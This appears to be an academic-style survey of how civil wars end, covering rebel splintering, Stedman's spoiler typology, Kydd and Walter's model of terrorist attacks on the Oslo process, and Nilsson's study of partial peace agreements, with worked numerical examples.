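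The simulation covers only some of the obstacles that David Cunningham describes. Its parties learn by simple rules and do not plan ahead, so they have no reason to sign late to get better terms. Parties change sides only in additional tests. The results are therefore good evidence that splitting need not prolong a war caused by mistaken beliefs about strength, but weaker evidence about wars where parties hold out or cannot trust one another.

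### Whether the peace lasts

Real wars can start again after the parties settle, unlike the simulated wars. Rudloff and Findley (2016), in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, examined civil wars since the Second World War and found that peace was shorter after wars in which armed groups had splintered. They attribute this to the splinter groups, which can become spoilers after the war.

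Research on whether splintering leads to renewed war has used two datasets and two methods. One method estimates the hazard rate of peace breaking down. The other compares wars in which groups splintered with wars in which they did not, but which seemed equally likely to produce a split based on their recorded features. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't account for unrecorded differences. For example, irreconcilable aims within a rebel movement could have caused both the split and the return to war.

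The two studies by Findley and Rudloff are compatible. A government might reach an agreement sooner with a divided opponent and then face a new rebellion from commanders who gained little from the deal. Rudloff and Findley warn governments that splitting a rebel group to end a war may shorten the peace that follows.

Caplan (2017) notes in *Why Peace Endures* that Rudloff and Findley found little evidence that peacekeeping lengthens peace, while several other research teams found that it does. The number of rebel groups may partly explain such disagreements. Kathleen Cunningham compared 25 international peacebuilding missions and found that the United Nations succeeded in about 63 per cent of the cases with one rebel group and 27 per cent of those with more. These percentages are rough because there were so few missions, and wars with many groups may have been harder to settle for other reasons.

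### Buying off a divided opposition

Driscoll (2012), in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?*, argues that a war can end through division among rebels, an idea he developed from the wars in Georgia and Tajikistan after the Soviet Union collapsed. Driscoll (2007), in *Exiting Anarchy*, describes how each country's government changed hands more than twice within a year while improvised militias fought in shifting coalitions. According to Shesterinina's review of his later book on the two countries, he argues that order returned because militia commanders joined the state, kept their men and shared in the income that came with power, not because of strong institutions, foreign intervention or disarmament.

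In Tajikistan, a coalition of militias called the Popular Front seized the capital in 1992 and installed Emomali Rahmonov, a little-known farm director, as president. The defeated opposition regrouped in Afghanistan and fought on. At first, Rahmonov could not control the commanders on his own side. In 1996 two who had helped install him marched on the capital, and he gave them government posts to make them stop. One of them, Mahmud Khoudobourdiev, rebelled again in August 1997. The security forces, which by then included former opposition commanders, routed him.

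Driscoll explains the president's growing strength with a formal model, which he sets out in a 2009 draft of the same paper. A civilian president needs the support of commanders who control at least a share *s* of the country's total armed strength. Peace brings foreign aid and investment, so a recognised government has wealth *v*\* to distribute. If commander *i* has a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of all armed strength, the commanders in the government together have *y*, and fighting would cost him *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, he can expect

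*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*\* / *y* − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>

from bringing the president down and fighting the others for everything.

Suppose there are ten equally strong commanders, and a government needs 60 per cent of the armed strength to survive. The wealth at stake is worth 100, and fighting costs each commander 5. If exactly six commanders support the president, any one of them can bring him down by leaving. Leaving would be worth 100/6 − 5, or about 11.7, to that commander, so the president has to pay each of the six that much, which totals 70 and leaves him 30. If all ten support him, five would have to leave together to bring him down. No commander can threaten him alone, so he can pay each of them almost nothing.

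This outcome needs two further conditions. First, commanders outside the government must have no good way to support themselves, or they would not join for so little. In Driscoll's model, a foreign sponsor can ruin the arrangement by giving them a comfortable alternative. Second, no commander can be strong enough to bring down the government by himself, because the president would always have to pay him. In the example, a commander would need more than 40 per cent of the armed strength to do this.

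The model also avoids part of the commitment problem. Commanders who join the government do not have to disarm and trust it, since they keep their men and can go back to war if it cheats them. In Tajikistan, many opposition commanders made their own arrangements before the formal peace agreement of 1997, keeping drug routes, rural strongholds or government jobs. Driscoll argues that the opposition's political leaders agreed to peace because the commanders had abandoned them. Kathleen Cunningham cites a statistical study by Sabine Otto that fits this account. In that study, groups formed by a split were the most likely to switch to the government's side.

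Driscoll identified 97 commanders who had each led at least 40 men. Between 1992 and 1997, 58 of them joined the state, and 16 of those still held their posts at the end of 2006. Once he accounted for region, commanders from the losing side kept their posts about as long as those from the winning side. Commanders with ties to Uzbekistan, which had backed rebellions against the government, lasted a median of 2.4 years, compared with 8.3 for the others. Many of the commanders who lost their posts later went to prison, fled the country or died violently.

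These figures support the claim that the president could divide his own supporters and remove them one by one. They are much weaker evidence that splitting an opposition ends wars. All the commanders come from Tajikistan, where the war did end, and the opposition had lost the capital before most of the bargaining began. A similar policy may have failed in other countries, but data on Tajik commanders would not show that.

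### When splitting helps or harms peace

A split can raise or lower the number of veto players, so the number of splits is a poor guide to their effect. Suppose a rebel army has 10,000 fighters, and a group needs at least 3,000 to survive by itself. Splitting in half turns one veto player into two. Splitting into ten equal groups leaves none, and the government can bargain with each separately or defeat them in turn. But if foreign money lets a group survive with 800 fighters, all ten are veto players. This may be why outside support matters so much in Driscoll's account.

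Whether a government can buy off a breakaway commander also depends on why he split. One who wanted a larger share may accept a post or a trade monopoly, but one who left because his leaders gave up the goal of independence is harder to buy off. Driscoll's model treats commanders as interchangeable, so it leaves out the second kind. The government also needs something to offer, and it must have no serious competitor for the commanders' loyalty. Where two governments claim the same country, as in Libya, commanders can sell their support to the higher bidder and sell it again later.

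An otherwise helpful split can be harmful if it happens after the group signs an agreement, because the government has already made its concessions but still faces some of the fighters they were meant to win over. When a group splits before signing, negotiators at least know that they have another party to satisfy or defeat.

Darfur had several conditions that make splitting harmful. The rebellion began in 2003 with two main groups, and both split in 2005 and 2006, partly over a peace settlement. Sudan's government recruited former rebels, as Tajikistan's had done, but some of its own militias joined the rebels. Fighting spread among the splinter groups, but none of them won. Chad's government was also exploiting divisions among the rebels, so commanders unhappy with Sudan's offer may have been able to turn to Chad instead.

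## How spoilers break peace agreements, and how they are managed

Spoilers are people who want to destroy a peace agreement. They may have refused to sign it, signed without meaning to keep their word, or broken away as commanders after their leaders signed. Stedman compared five attempts to stop spoilers in the 1990s and concluded that success depended mainly on how the agreement's custodians behaved. Custodians are outside states or organisations that oversee how a peace agreement is carried out, and the United Nations was the main one in all five cases.

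### Stedman's types and strategies

Stedman sorts spoilers mainly by what they want. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers. It may still fight hard, because a limited demand can be non-negotiable. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not change its aims, however great its losses. A greedy spoiler lies between the two. The less it expects to lose by fighting, the more it demands.

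It also matters whether leaders or followers drive the behaviour. If leaders do, a new leader can turn a total spoiler into a limited one. Stedman notes that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith. If followers do, a leader who would privately accept a deal may stall because he fears his own side.

Custodians have used three broad strategies:

- **Inducement** means giving the spoiler what it wants. That could be protection if it is afraid, a larger share if it thinks the deal unfair, or recognition if it thinks its cause just.
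- **Socialization** means setting rules of acceptable behaviour, rewarding and punishing the spoiler according to them, and trying to persuade its leaders and the public that the rules are worth having.
- **Coercion** means punishing the spoiler or reducing its ability to do harm. Besides threatening or using force, a custodian can threaten to withdraw from the country. It can also use what Stedman calls the departing-train strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead on a fixed timetable whether or not the spoiler is on board.

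Stedman recommends inducement for limited spoilers if the other parties can accept their demands. Greedy spoilers need long-term socialization, with enough coercion to set limits, because concessions alone encourage them to ask for more. With total spoilers, the custodian (the outside actor overseeing the peace process) should either defeat them or continue the process without them. Concessions strengthen total spoilers, threats rarely change their behavior, and the custodian's withdrawal would give them what they want.

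| Spoiler | Type, according to Stedman | Main strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITA (Angola) | Greedy | Inducement | Returned to war |
| RENAMO (Mozambique) | Limited | Inducement and socialization | Became a parliamentary party |
| CDR (Rwanda) | Total | Threat of withdrawal | Took part in genocide |
| Khmer Rouge (Cambodia) | Total | Departing train | Lost influence and later split |
| State of Cambodia (the existing government) | Greedy | Inducement | Lost an election but kept much of its power |

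### Angola and Mozambique

Angola's 1991 peace agreement gave nothing to the loser of the coming election because the government and UNITA, each expecting to win, had rejected power-sharing. While the two armies waited in assembly areas, UNITA's troops kept their discipline and many government soldiers deserted, so the peace process made UNITA stronger. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, won about 40 per cent of the presidential vote in September 1992, against 49.5 per cent for President dos Santos. Savimbi alleged fraud, although the UN's quick count matched the official result, and his army began seizing territory.

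American diplomats in Angola wanted to give Savimbi an ultimatum backed by military force. Officials in Washington thought he only wanted a better deal and pressed the election's winners to share power with him, but he kept fighting. Serious talks resumed in November 1993. By then the government had rearmed and won back territory, the United States had recognised the government, and the UN had imposed sanctions on UNITA.

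In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in October 1992 and then boycotted its implementation for three months. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, had a $15 million fund from Italy to help RENAMO become a political party, and he could release the money as RENAMO complied. The heads of neighbouring states met RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, who wanted recognition as a nationalist and a fighter for democracy. Stedman counts this as socialization because Dhlakama's new standing depended on his keeping the peace.

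The concessions also led to new demands. Ajello threatened to withdraw the UN mission, which worked for a while, but the threat lost credibility as the election approached because the UN had spent $800 million and was not going to leave without holding the vote. When RENAMO tried to boycott the election of October 1994, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept obstruction. RENAMO took part, lost, and took its seats in parliament.

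Both custodians relied on inducement, and Stedman attributes the opposite results largely to the type of spoiler. But UNITA also had diamond mines and an army that its generals thought could take the country in a surprise attack. RENAMO had no comparable income and only a few thousand troops in reserve. Those differences might explain the results just as well.

The types are also hard to assign, and a custodian has to assign them before the outcome is known. Stedman classes UNITA as greedy, yet he describes its leader, Savimbi, as seeing the conflict in all-or-nothing terms and believing he had a right to rule all of Angola, which sounds more like a total spoiler. RENAMO's brutality had earned it the nickname "Khmer Rouge of Africa", and experienced observers of Mozambique disputed that its aims were limited.

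### When pressure on one spoiler helps another

Rwanda's agreement of August 1993 excluded the CDR, the hardline Hutu party, but contained no plan for dealing with it. The signatories hoped a strong UN force would do so. After its disastrous experience in Somalia, the UN sent a smaller force than the signatories had agreed on. Meanwhile President Habyarimana, who had signed the agreement, kept delaying the transitional government it required.

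In January 1994 an informant from the government side warned the UN force that militias were training for genocide. The informant said the extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave, and to attack the transitional government when it took office. The UN responded by pressuring Habyarimana. In early April the Security Council warned that the peacekeepers would leave unless the parties carried out the agreement. On 6 April Habyarimana promised to install the new government, and that night assassins killed him. The Presidential Guard and the CDR immediately began murdering moderate Hutu politicians, and their militias began killing Tutsi across the country. The Guard also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers.

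In Stedman's reading, Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who feared his own followers, and the CDR was a total spoiler that he did not control. The threat to withdraw worked on the president but emboldened the CDR by suggesting that the UN was not committed to the agreement. The threat may also have brought the extremists' attack closer. If the January warning was accurate, they were waiting for the new government to take office, and the threat persuaded Habyarimana to install it.

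Cambodia also had two spoilers. One was the Khmer Rouge, who had caused nearly two million deaths while in power. They signed the Paris peace agreement in 1991 but refused to disarm in 1992, demanding that the UN dismantle the existing government's administration and expel ethnic Vietnamese residents. The UN's representative, Yasushi Akashi, rejected these demands and went ahead with an election planned for May 1993, but left the Khmer Rouge free to rejoin the peace process. China and Thailand, which had influence over the Khmer Rouge, backed the election. Peacekeepers moved to protect it, with help from soldiers of the other Cambodian parties.

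The Khmer Rouge launched no major offensive against the vote. A severe split weakened them in 1996, and rebellious soldiers deposed their leader, Pol Pot, the following year. This is Stedman's model example of a departing train, although the defections came three years after the UN had left and probably had other causes too.

The strategy made the UN dependent on the existing government, the State of Cambodia, because there could be no election if it also left the process. The government's police beat and killed opposition members during the campaign, and the UN rarely punished the violence. After losing the election, the government organised riots, and some of its officials declared that one region was seceding. The UN then accepted a coalition that gave the losing government more power than its votes justified. In July 1997 its leader, Hun Sen, attacked his coalition partners and drove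 the prince who had won the election into exile. Stedman argues that Akashi had more influence than he realised, since Hun Sen's government wanted the international recognition that an election would bring.

Stedman blames many of these misjudgements on the custodians' own habits and loyalties. The United States had armed Savimbi for years, and French officers had close ties to Rwanda's Presidential Guard. UN officials tended to assume that anyone who signed an agreement did so in good faith. In Cambodia they came to see the election as the mission's whole purpose, so they were reluctant to confront a party whose cooperation they needed to hold it.

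### How one attack can undo a deal

UNITA had a large army, but even a small attack can revive the fear that the other side will cheat, which Walter described among parties about to disarm. Kydd and Walter argue in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that attacks have this effect because neither side can easily see how hard the other is trying to restrain its own extremists. Each side therefore judges the other largely by whether attacks occur.

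Suppose a government has signed an agreement with moderate rebel leaders and thinks the probability that they are sincere is 0.7. If they are sincere, they will try to stop extremists, and the chance of an attack in any month is 0.3. If they are not, the chance is 0.8. After a month with an attack, the probability that they are sincere is

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 / 0.45 ≈ 0.47.

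After a month without one, it is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.49 / 0.55 ≈ 0.89.

Whether the government then abandons the agreement depends on what it could gain or lose by continuing. If it would gain *G* from continuing with a sincere partner and lose *L* from continuing with an insincere one, it should continue only while its belief that the partner is sincere is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). When the gain and the loss are equal, this threshold is 0.5, so a single attack ends the agreement. Leaving after that first attack is reasonable, but the partner is sincere in 47 per cent of the cases where the government does so.

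An agreement can survive more violence if the government initially trusts its partner more. If its belief started at 0.9, one attack would lower it only to 0.77. The agreement is also safer if the government has less to lose. If *L* is half of *G*, the threshold falls to one third, and the government's belief would fall below the threshold only after attacks in two consecutive months.

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), an earlier article by Kydd and Walter, formally models this problem. Its main result is that extremists are more likely to succeed when the other side thinks the moderates are strong. If everyone believes the moderate leaders could stop the violence, an attack looks like proof that they do not want to.

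In the example, suppose the rebel leaders are so weak that an attack occurs in a given month with probability 0.7 even when the leaders are sincere. An attack then lowers the government's belief only from 0.70 to 0.67, and the belief would fall below 0.5 only after seven consecutive months with attacks. Weak leaders also benefit less from calm, since a month without an attack raises the government's belief to 0.78 instead of 0.89.

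A government might still abandon an agreement with leaders it considers sincere but unable to stop attacks. Kydd and Walter write that attacks are meant to show that moderates "will not or cannot" stop terrorism. Their result about strength depends on the government caring mainly about whether moderates are unwilling, rather than unable, to stop it. This seems most likely when the violence is limited and the biggest danger is that the partner itself will return to war.

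They advise building trust and making each side less vulnerable, neither of which requires catching the extremists first. An outside monitor can help by reporting whether the moderates are really trying to prevent attacks. If the monitor is right nine times out of ten, and its errors are unrelated to whether an attack occurs, a favourable report would raise the government's belief after an attack from 0.47 to 0.89. Outside enforcement can increase the penalty for cheating, and power-sharing can limit how much stronger one side becomes after signing.

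### Hamas and the Oslo process

Kydd and Walter applied their model to the peace process that began with the Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in September 1993. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist group, opposed the process and attacked Israelis repeatedly. The attacks' effects varied a good deal, and Kydd and Walter related this to what Israelis thought of the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat.

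| Hamas attacks | Stage of the peace process | Israeli view of Arafat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1993 | Just after the first Oslo accord | Unable to stop all attacks | Implementation began |
| April 1994 | Before the Cairo agreement | Unable to stop all attacks | The parties signed in May |
| October 1994 | Before Israel's treaty with Jordan | Weak and losing support | Israel and Jordan signed |
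| February–March 1996 | After Arafat's election victory | Strong but unwilling to act | The governing Labor Party lost the May election |
| July–October 1998 | Before the Wye agreement | Making more effort | The parties signed in October |
| December 2000–February 2001 | Before an Israeli election | Strong but unwilling to act | Labor lost again |

Opinion polls from the time fit this explanation. Just before the first Oslo accord, most Israelis supported it, though 75 per cent expected it to increase violence. In 1994 only 35 per cent thought the PLO could control terrorism even after taking over Gaza and Jericho. Israelis therefore learned little from the early attacks. In January 1996 Arafat won 88 per cent of the vote in the first Palestinian election, with a high turnout in Gaza, where Hamas was based. His win made it harder to excuse him as too weak to act, and Israeli support for the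 peace process fell sharply when the bombings resumed.

The Wye agreement shows how an agreement's terms can protect it. Israel did not have to withdraw from more territory until the Palestinian side met security requirements, and the US Central Intelligence Agency was to verify that those requirements were met. The agreement went through despite ten attacks in the preceding months. But Israeli support for the peace process had also recovered by then, from 44 per cent in August 1997 to 57 per cent in October 1998, so the monitoring may not be the only reason the agreement went through.

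The evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations for the two apparent successes. The 1996 bombings killed dozens of people, while the attacks of late 1993 killed three, and the higher death toll could have turned voters against the process whatever they thought of Arafat. An Israeli extremist had assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin a few months before the bombings. Rabin's successor lost the May election by about one percentage point, so the bombings could have changed the result by swaying very few voters. In 2001 the attacks followed failed talks at Camp David and the start of a Palestinian uprising. Kydd and Walter accept that Hamas was not solely responsible for Labor's defeat that year.

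Revenge is another possible motive for the 1996 bombings, since Israel had killed Hamas's leading bomb maker that January. Kydd and Walter answer with a study of events from 1991 to 1995, in which Israel tended to reciprocate Palestinian behaviour but Palestinians did not reciprocate Israel's. The data end before the killing and combine Hamas with the PLO and other groups, so they can't rule out revenge here.

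Other accounts agree that the violence did serious damage. Sela writes that attacks by Arab militants deepened Israelis' doubts about further concessions and led to the election of Benjamin Netanyahu, who opposed the Oslo accords. A Washington Institute article based on interviews with some 75 negotiators and experts describes three occasions between 1993 and 1996 when violence undermined the talks. On one of them, in February 1994, the Jewish extremist Baruch Goldstein shot Muslim worshippers in Hebron, and Palestinians then had to judge whether Israel could and would restrain its own extremists.

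Israel's negotiators had made little provision for Hamas. According to *Missing the Spoiler*, a study of Israeli policy during the Oslo talks, they assumed that the PLO would deal with Hamas because doing so was clearly in its interest, and they never discussed the matter in detail. The signatories of Rwanda's agreement similarly left the CDR to a UN force that turned out to be too small. Israel's assumption was especially risky if Kydd and Walter are right, because it encouraged Israelis to see any later failure by the PLO to stop Hamas as unwillingness.

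### Power and opportunity

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argue in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007) that opportunity and relative power matter more than a spoiler's type. On this view, a party that signed in good faith may return to war if it discovers that it could win, and a party that wants total power may keep the peace if it has no chance of getting it. Custodians would therefore do better to change what spoilers can do than to work out their true aims.

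Stedman's cases give this argument a good deal of support. UNITA went back to war when it had the stronger army and its own income. RENAMO, which had neither, settled. The Khmer Rouge weakened after losing China's aid, even though Stedman thinks their aims never changed. He also comes close to accepting the argument when he defines a greedy spoiler as one whose aims depend on its opportunities.

Rwanda is harder to explain by power alone. The Hutu extremists faced an army that had already come close to taking the capital, and they lost the war within about three months of starting the genocide. A group guided only by the balance of power would have had strong reasons to bargain. The small size of the UN force explains why the extremists were able to act, but explaining why they chose mass murder over a share of government requires looking at their aims.

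The disagreement matters most to a custodian that cannot tell what kind of spoiler it faces. Suppose, as an invented example, that concessions keep the peace with probability 0.8 if the spoiler is limited and 0.2 if it is not, while cutting off its weapons and money keeps the peace with probability 0.5 in either case. Concessions are then better only if the spoiler is more likely than not to be limited. A custodian that considered both possibilities equally likely would do equally well with either policy, and one that thought the spoiler was probably greedy should cut off its supplies. This shows why a custodian that cannot diagnose a spoiler's aims might focus on its opportunities instead. A custodian could also do both, as Ajello did in Mozambique, largely because RENAMO had no other source of money.

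Stedman also takes power into account. He stresses diamonds, foreign backers and the size of armies throughout his case studies, and he advises against offering inducements to a party with other sources of income. It is still disputed how much knowing a spoiler's type helps a custodian who already knows these things. Five cases, chosen partly to develop the theory, are too few to settle the dispute.

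### Rivalry within a movement

A group may attack a peace process because of who would benefit from it, whatever the terms. Wendy Pearlman makes this argument about the Palestinians in *Spoiling Inside and Out* (2009). She argues that organisations within a movement use both negotiation and violence to compete for its leadership. An agreement that brings money and recognition to one organisation threatens its rivals, who may turn to spoiling even if they could have accepted the same terms had they been the ones to benefit.

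Kydd and Walter describe a similar motive, which they call outbidding. People who are unsure which organisation will defend them best may prefer a hard-line one, because it will refuse poor offers and can't easily be bought. An organisation can use violence to show that it is hard-line. Because these attacks are meant mainly to attract supporters, they may continue even when they have no prospect of winning a concession or stopping a treaty.

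The two motives are difficult to tell apart in the Palestinian case. Arafat's landslide in January 1996 raised Israeli expectations of him, which made him easier to discredit, but it also made Hamas look marginal among Palestinians. Either effect would have given Hamas a reason to attack. Hamas's relative restraint during Israel's 1999 election fits the trust model better, because attacks then would probably have helped Netanyahu's hard-line government, and so helped Hamas stall the talks, only if voters reacted as they had in 1996. Kydd and Walter think Hamas expected voters to blame Netanyahu for the violence this time, since he was the sitting prime minister. The trust model is not easy to test because it can accommodate both reactions.

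Crews (2025) lists misperception, commitment problems, and political competition within both the Israeli and the Palestinian sides among the causes of Oslo's collapse. These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Monitoring can reassure the Israelis but does nothing for an organisation that fears losing its followers. Kydd and Walter suggest countering outbidding by encouraging rivals to unite, or by giving concessions to non-violent groups so that their supporters can see the benefits.

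### Who gets called a spoiler

Calling a party a spoiler implies that the peace process deserves protection from it. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, object that a process may be unfair or imposed from outside, and that a party may rationally object to its terms. The party may be trying to improve the process even if those who designed it see sabotage. They conclude that spoiling is in some ways a normal part of peacemaking and can even be a sign of progress.

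Cambodia provides some evidence for this. Stedman acknowledges that the Khmer Rouge had a point when they complained that the UN never took control of the existing government's administration, as the Paris agreement required. The UN concentrated on the Khmer Rouge as the threat to peace and overlooked the government, whose police were killing opposition members. It needed the government for the election but could do without the Khmer Rouge, so it labelled the Khmer Rouge the spoiler.

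Newman and Richmond also think that mediators can create spoilers. Outsiders bring money and recognition, favour some parties over others, and may make concessions to a violent group because they don't want their own efforts to fail. A weak group can then use atrocities to gain influence that it could not have gained by fighting or by winning votes. Burundi's mediators had a similar effect when they negotiated with breakaway commanders.

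Stedman would still want custodians to judge the parties' demands. In both of his successful cases, outside governments agreed on which demands were legitimate, and he thinks this agreement was a large part of why they succeeded. Refusing to judge also has consequences, as in the Rwandan genocide, when the UN and the United States spent two months urging the perpetrators and the rebels to agree on a ceasefire and return to talks.

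The two positions overlap, since Newman and Richmond accept that some groups have clear incentives to keep a conflict going and that compromise cannot resolve every war. E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* quotes their phrase "devious objectives" for parties that join talks to buy time or escape international pressure. Their criticism is most useful before a custodian chooses its strategy, when the custodian can still ask whether the objection is reasonable and whether it would accept the same conduct from a party it liked.

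### How often spoiling ends an agreement

Famous failures such as Angola and Rwanda make spoiling look more dangerous than it is. Suppose spoilers attack 60 out of 100 agreements, and 18 of those 60 collapse, compared with 6 of the 40 that nobody attacks. Someone who studied only the 24 collapses would find spoilers in three quarters of them. Yet 70 per cent of the attacked agreements would have survived, and their collapse rate would be 30 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the rest. Researchers therefore need data on agreements that lasted as well as those that collapsed.

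Reiter (2016) assembled a global dataset of spoiling after civil war peace agreements made from 1990 to 2011. He concludes that such violence is serious but predictable and manageable. He also separates violence meant to end an agreement from violence meant to change it, for example to get better terms or to force another party to keep a promise. A group that uses violence to gain more ministries needs the agreement to survive so that it can run them. This supports Newman and Richmond's claim that spoiling need not mean a peace process is failing. But Reiter warns that it sometimes does, when a group makes impossible demands or complains insincerely that others have broken their promises.

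Even complete data would not directly show how many agreements spoilers destroyed, because spoilers choose which agreements to attack. If they attack mainly when they expect to succeed, as Kydd and Walter believe Hamas did, the agreements they attack were already fragile, and comparing these with agreements that were not attacked would overstate the harm spoilers do. If they attack mainly when peace is close, their targets may be unusually sound agreements, and the comparison would understate it.

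The result also depends on what counts as the end of an agreement, because an agreement can hold among its signatories while people outside it go on killing. Nilsson's *Partial Peace* found that violence by excluded rebel groups did not affect whether the signatories kept the peace with one another. This is consistent with Kydd and Walter's model, which predicts little damage from attacks that everyone expected, but it suggests that the collapses they describe are not the usual outcome.

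Ottmann's *Peace for our time?* relates this violence by outsiders to power-sharing. He argues that a power-sharing deal, by deciding who gets posts and resources, affects both the remaining rebels' incentive to rebel and the state's capacity to fight them. Concessions that keep one party loyal may therefore give another more to fight for. Custodians who judge an inducement only by its effect on its recipient would miss this.

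Foreign governments can also sustain spoilers after a war ends. Ogutcu Fu (2020), in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, argues that states that intervened in a civil war continue to influence their wartime allies after an agreement, and examines how this affects how long agreements last. Stedman's cases are consistent with this argument. South Africa wanted peace in Mozambique by the time RENAMO signed, and China had stopped aiding the Khmer Rouge, whereas Savimbi could still get arms and fuel through Zaire. A custodian may therefore achieve more by talking to a spoiler's suppliers than by offering the spoiler another ministry.

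## What happens when a settlement leaves some groups out

Getting every armed group to sign a peace agreement is an obvious precaution if groups left out can wreck it. Nilsson quotes several writers on negotiation who recommend this. Fen Osler Hampson thought it essential that all the warring parties take part in negotiations, and Roy Licklider warned mediators against easy deals with moderates. But an all-party settlement, signed by the government and every active armed group, can take many years to negotiate. A partial settlement, which at least one active armed group has not signed, may be possible much sooner. Until Nilsson's study, nobody had tested statistically whether partial settlements are less durable.

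### Peace among signatories and peace in the country

Nilsson used Uppsala University's data on 82 peace agreements from 40 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. She included any agreement that settled at least part of the dispute between a government and a rebel group, even a minor one. Nine of the agreements were from Chad. She then followed 84 government-rebel pairs to the end of 2004 and counted a pair as returning to war if fighting between them killed at least 25 people in a year.

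Nilsson counted an agreement as partial if any rebel group that had been fighting stayed outside it. Groups that had signed an earlier agreement and kept the peace still counted as included when the government signed a new one with another group. If they had gone back to war, they counted as outside any later agreement they did not join. In conflicts with only one rebel group, every agreement included all parties by definition, so she marked those conflicts separately. This let her compare partial and all-party agreements in wars with several groups.

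She also measured peace among the signatories separately from peace in the whole conflict. In Colombia, for example, the government signed an agreement with a rebel group called the EPL in 1991, and fighting between them did not reach 25 deaths in a year until 2004, so peace among the signatories lasted 13 years. Two other groups, the FARC and the ELN, had not signed and never stopped fighting, so the agreement immediately failed to bring peace to the whole conflict.

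Nilsson estimated Cox models that controlled for the war's length and intensity, whether it was over territory or control of the government, and whether peacekeepers were present. The table gives her results as multiples of risk, so 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the risk of renewed fighting. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from the test statistics she reports.

| Comparison | Risk of renewed fighting | Range |
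|---|---|---|
| Partial against all-party agreements, fighting among signatories | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Partial against all-party agreements, fighting by anyone | 1.84 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Groups outside an agreement against groups inside | 2.00 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Individual signatories, if the agreement left someone out | 1.14 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Individual signatories, while an outsider was fighting | 1.05 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

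Leaving a group out raised the risk of fighting somewhere in the conflict by 84 per cent, but Nilsson could not detect any increase in the risk that the signatories would fight each other. In a rougher calculation, she estimated that a signatory would stay at peace for about eight years and an outsider for about two. Among partial agreements alone, the estimates were six years for signatories and one and a half for outsiders.

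Her conclusion that outsiders' violence "does not affect" the signatories is too strong for these numbers. Signatories returned to war only 33 times in the data on pairs, and the last range in the table is so wide that an outsider's attacks could more than double the risk without the study detecting it. The first row is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with an increase of much more than 40 per cent.

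The evidence that leaving groups out damages the wider peace is not completely secure either. The effect stops being statistically significant when Nilsson controls for the number of parties instead of separating out the two-party wars. The gap between outsiders and signatories also loses significance when she adds power-sharing to the model. She replies that outsiders rarely get a share of power, so power-sharing may be part of the reason signatories keep the peace. If so, holding it constant hides some of the effect of signing. That seems right to methodologists who worry about controlling for a consequence of the thing being studied, but it also means that signing might achieve much less for peace when a group gets no share of power.

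### Violence that the signatories expect

Nilsson's explanation is that signatories know which groups have refused to sign, expect those groups to go on fighting, and sign only if the agreement is worth having anyway. Later attacks by those groups therefore give the signatories no reason to change their minds.

Suppose a deal would be worth 0.5 to a rebel group if all fighting stopped, and continued war is worth 0.35. If attacks by a group left out of the deal would lower the deal's value to 0.4, the rebels still do better by signing, and by keeping the peace once the attacks begin. If the attacks are certain to happen and would lower the deal's value to 0.3, the rebels won't sign. The case then never appears in Nilsson's data, because there is no agreement that could collapse.

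Nilsson's argument is weaker when violence is possible but unlikely. If the group sees a 30% chance of those more damaging attacks, the deal is worth 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average, so it signs. If the attacks happen, the deal is worth only 0.3 and the group would rather go back to war. The argument therefore fits outsiders like the FARC, whose intentions were obvious in 1991, better than opponents whose strength or plans the signatories have misjudged. Nilsson accepts that signatories cannot anticipate every move.

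Nilsson's comparison covers only signed agreements, so it leaves out any that the parties abandoned because an outsider would have made them worthless. She says that a proper test of whether a partial settlement is better than none would also need to include wars that had no agreement. Groups that are tired of fighting may also be more likely both to sign and to stay at peace afterwards, which would make signing look more effective than it is.

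### Which groups stay outside

DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery examined civil war peace agreements from 1945 to 2013 and found that it is possible to predict which groups will be excluded. They write that a government may settle with one group at a time because it wants the first deal to lead to others, or because it wants to free its army to concentrate on the remaining groups. Those groups have to guess which motive the government has, and a government that plans to fight them has good reason to pretend it wants more deals.

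If governments mostly leave out groups they expect to defeat, partial settlements in Nilsson's data will look safer than a settlement that omits a strong group would be. Partial settlements will look more dangerous than they are if governments mostly leave out groups with impossible demands, because those groups would have fought on or blocked the talks even if they had been included.

DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery also found that political power-sharing and help from third parties were the important factors in bringing excluded groups into the peace later. Nilsson similarly found that agreements with some form of power-sharing had about half the risk of renewed fighting by anyone. A group outside such an agreement can see that the government does give posts to former enemies, but also that the posts are running out, which might encourage it to settle quickly or to fight for a new division.

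Armed groups left out of a settlement may undermine it in a way that Nilsson's data would miss. While they remain active, dissatisfied members of a signatory group can join them. In Uganda, the UPDA, the military wing of a large northern rebel movement, made peace with the government in 1988, but some of its best-trained fighters joined Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army. Former UPDA officers became his senior commanders. A dataset that follows groups by name can record the UPDA's war as ended and Kony's as a separate war, even though the second grew partly out of the settlement of the first.

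The Philippines presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Nilsson counts the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), which signed an agreement in 1996, as having kept the peace, but she adds in a note that a faction later fought the government. Whether the MNLF returned to war depends on whether that faction still counts as the MNLF.

### The Philippines and Chad

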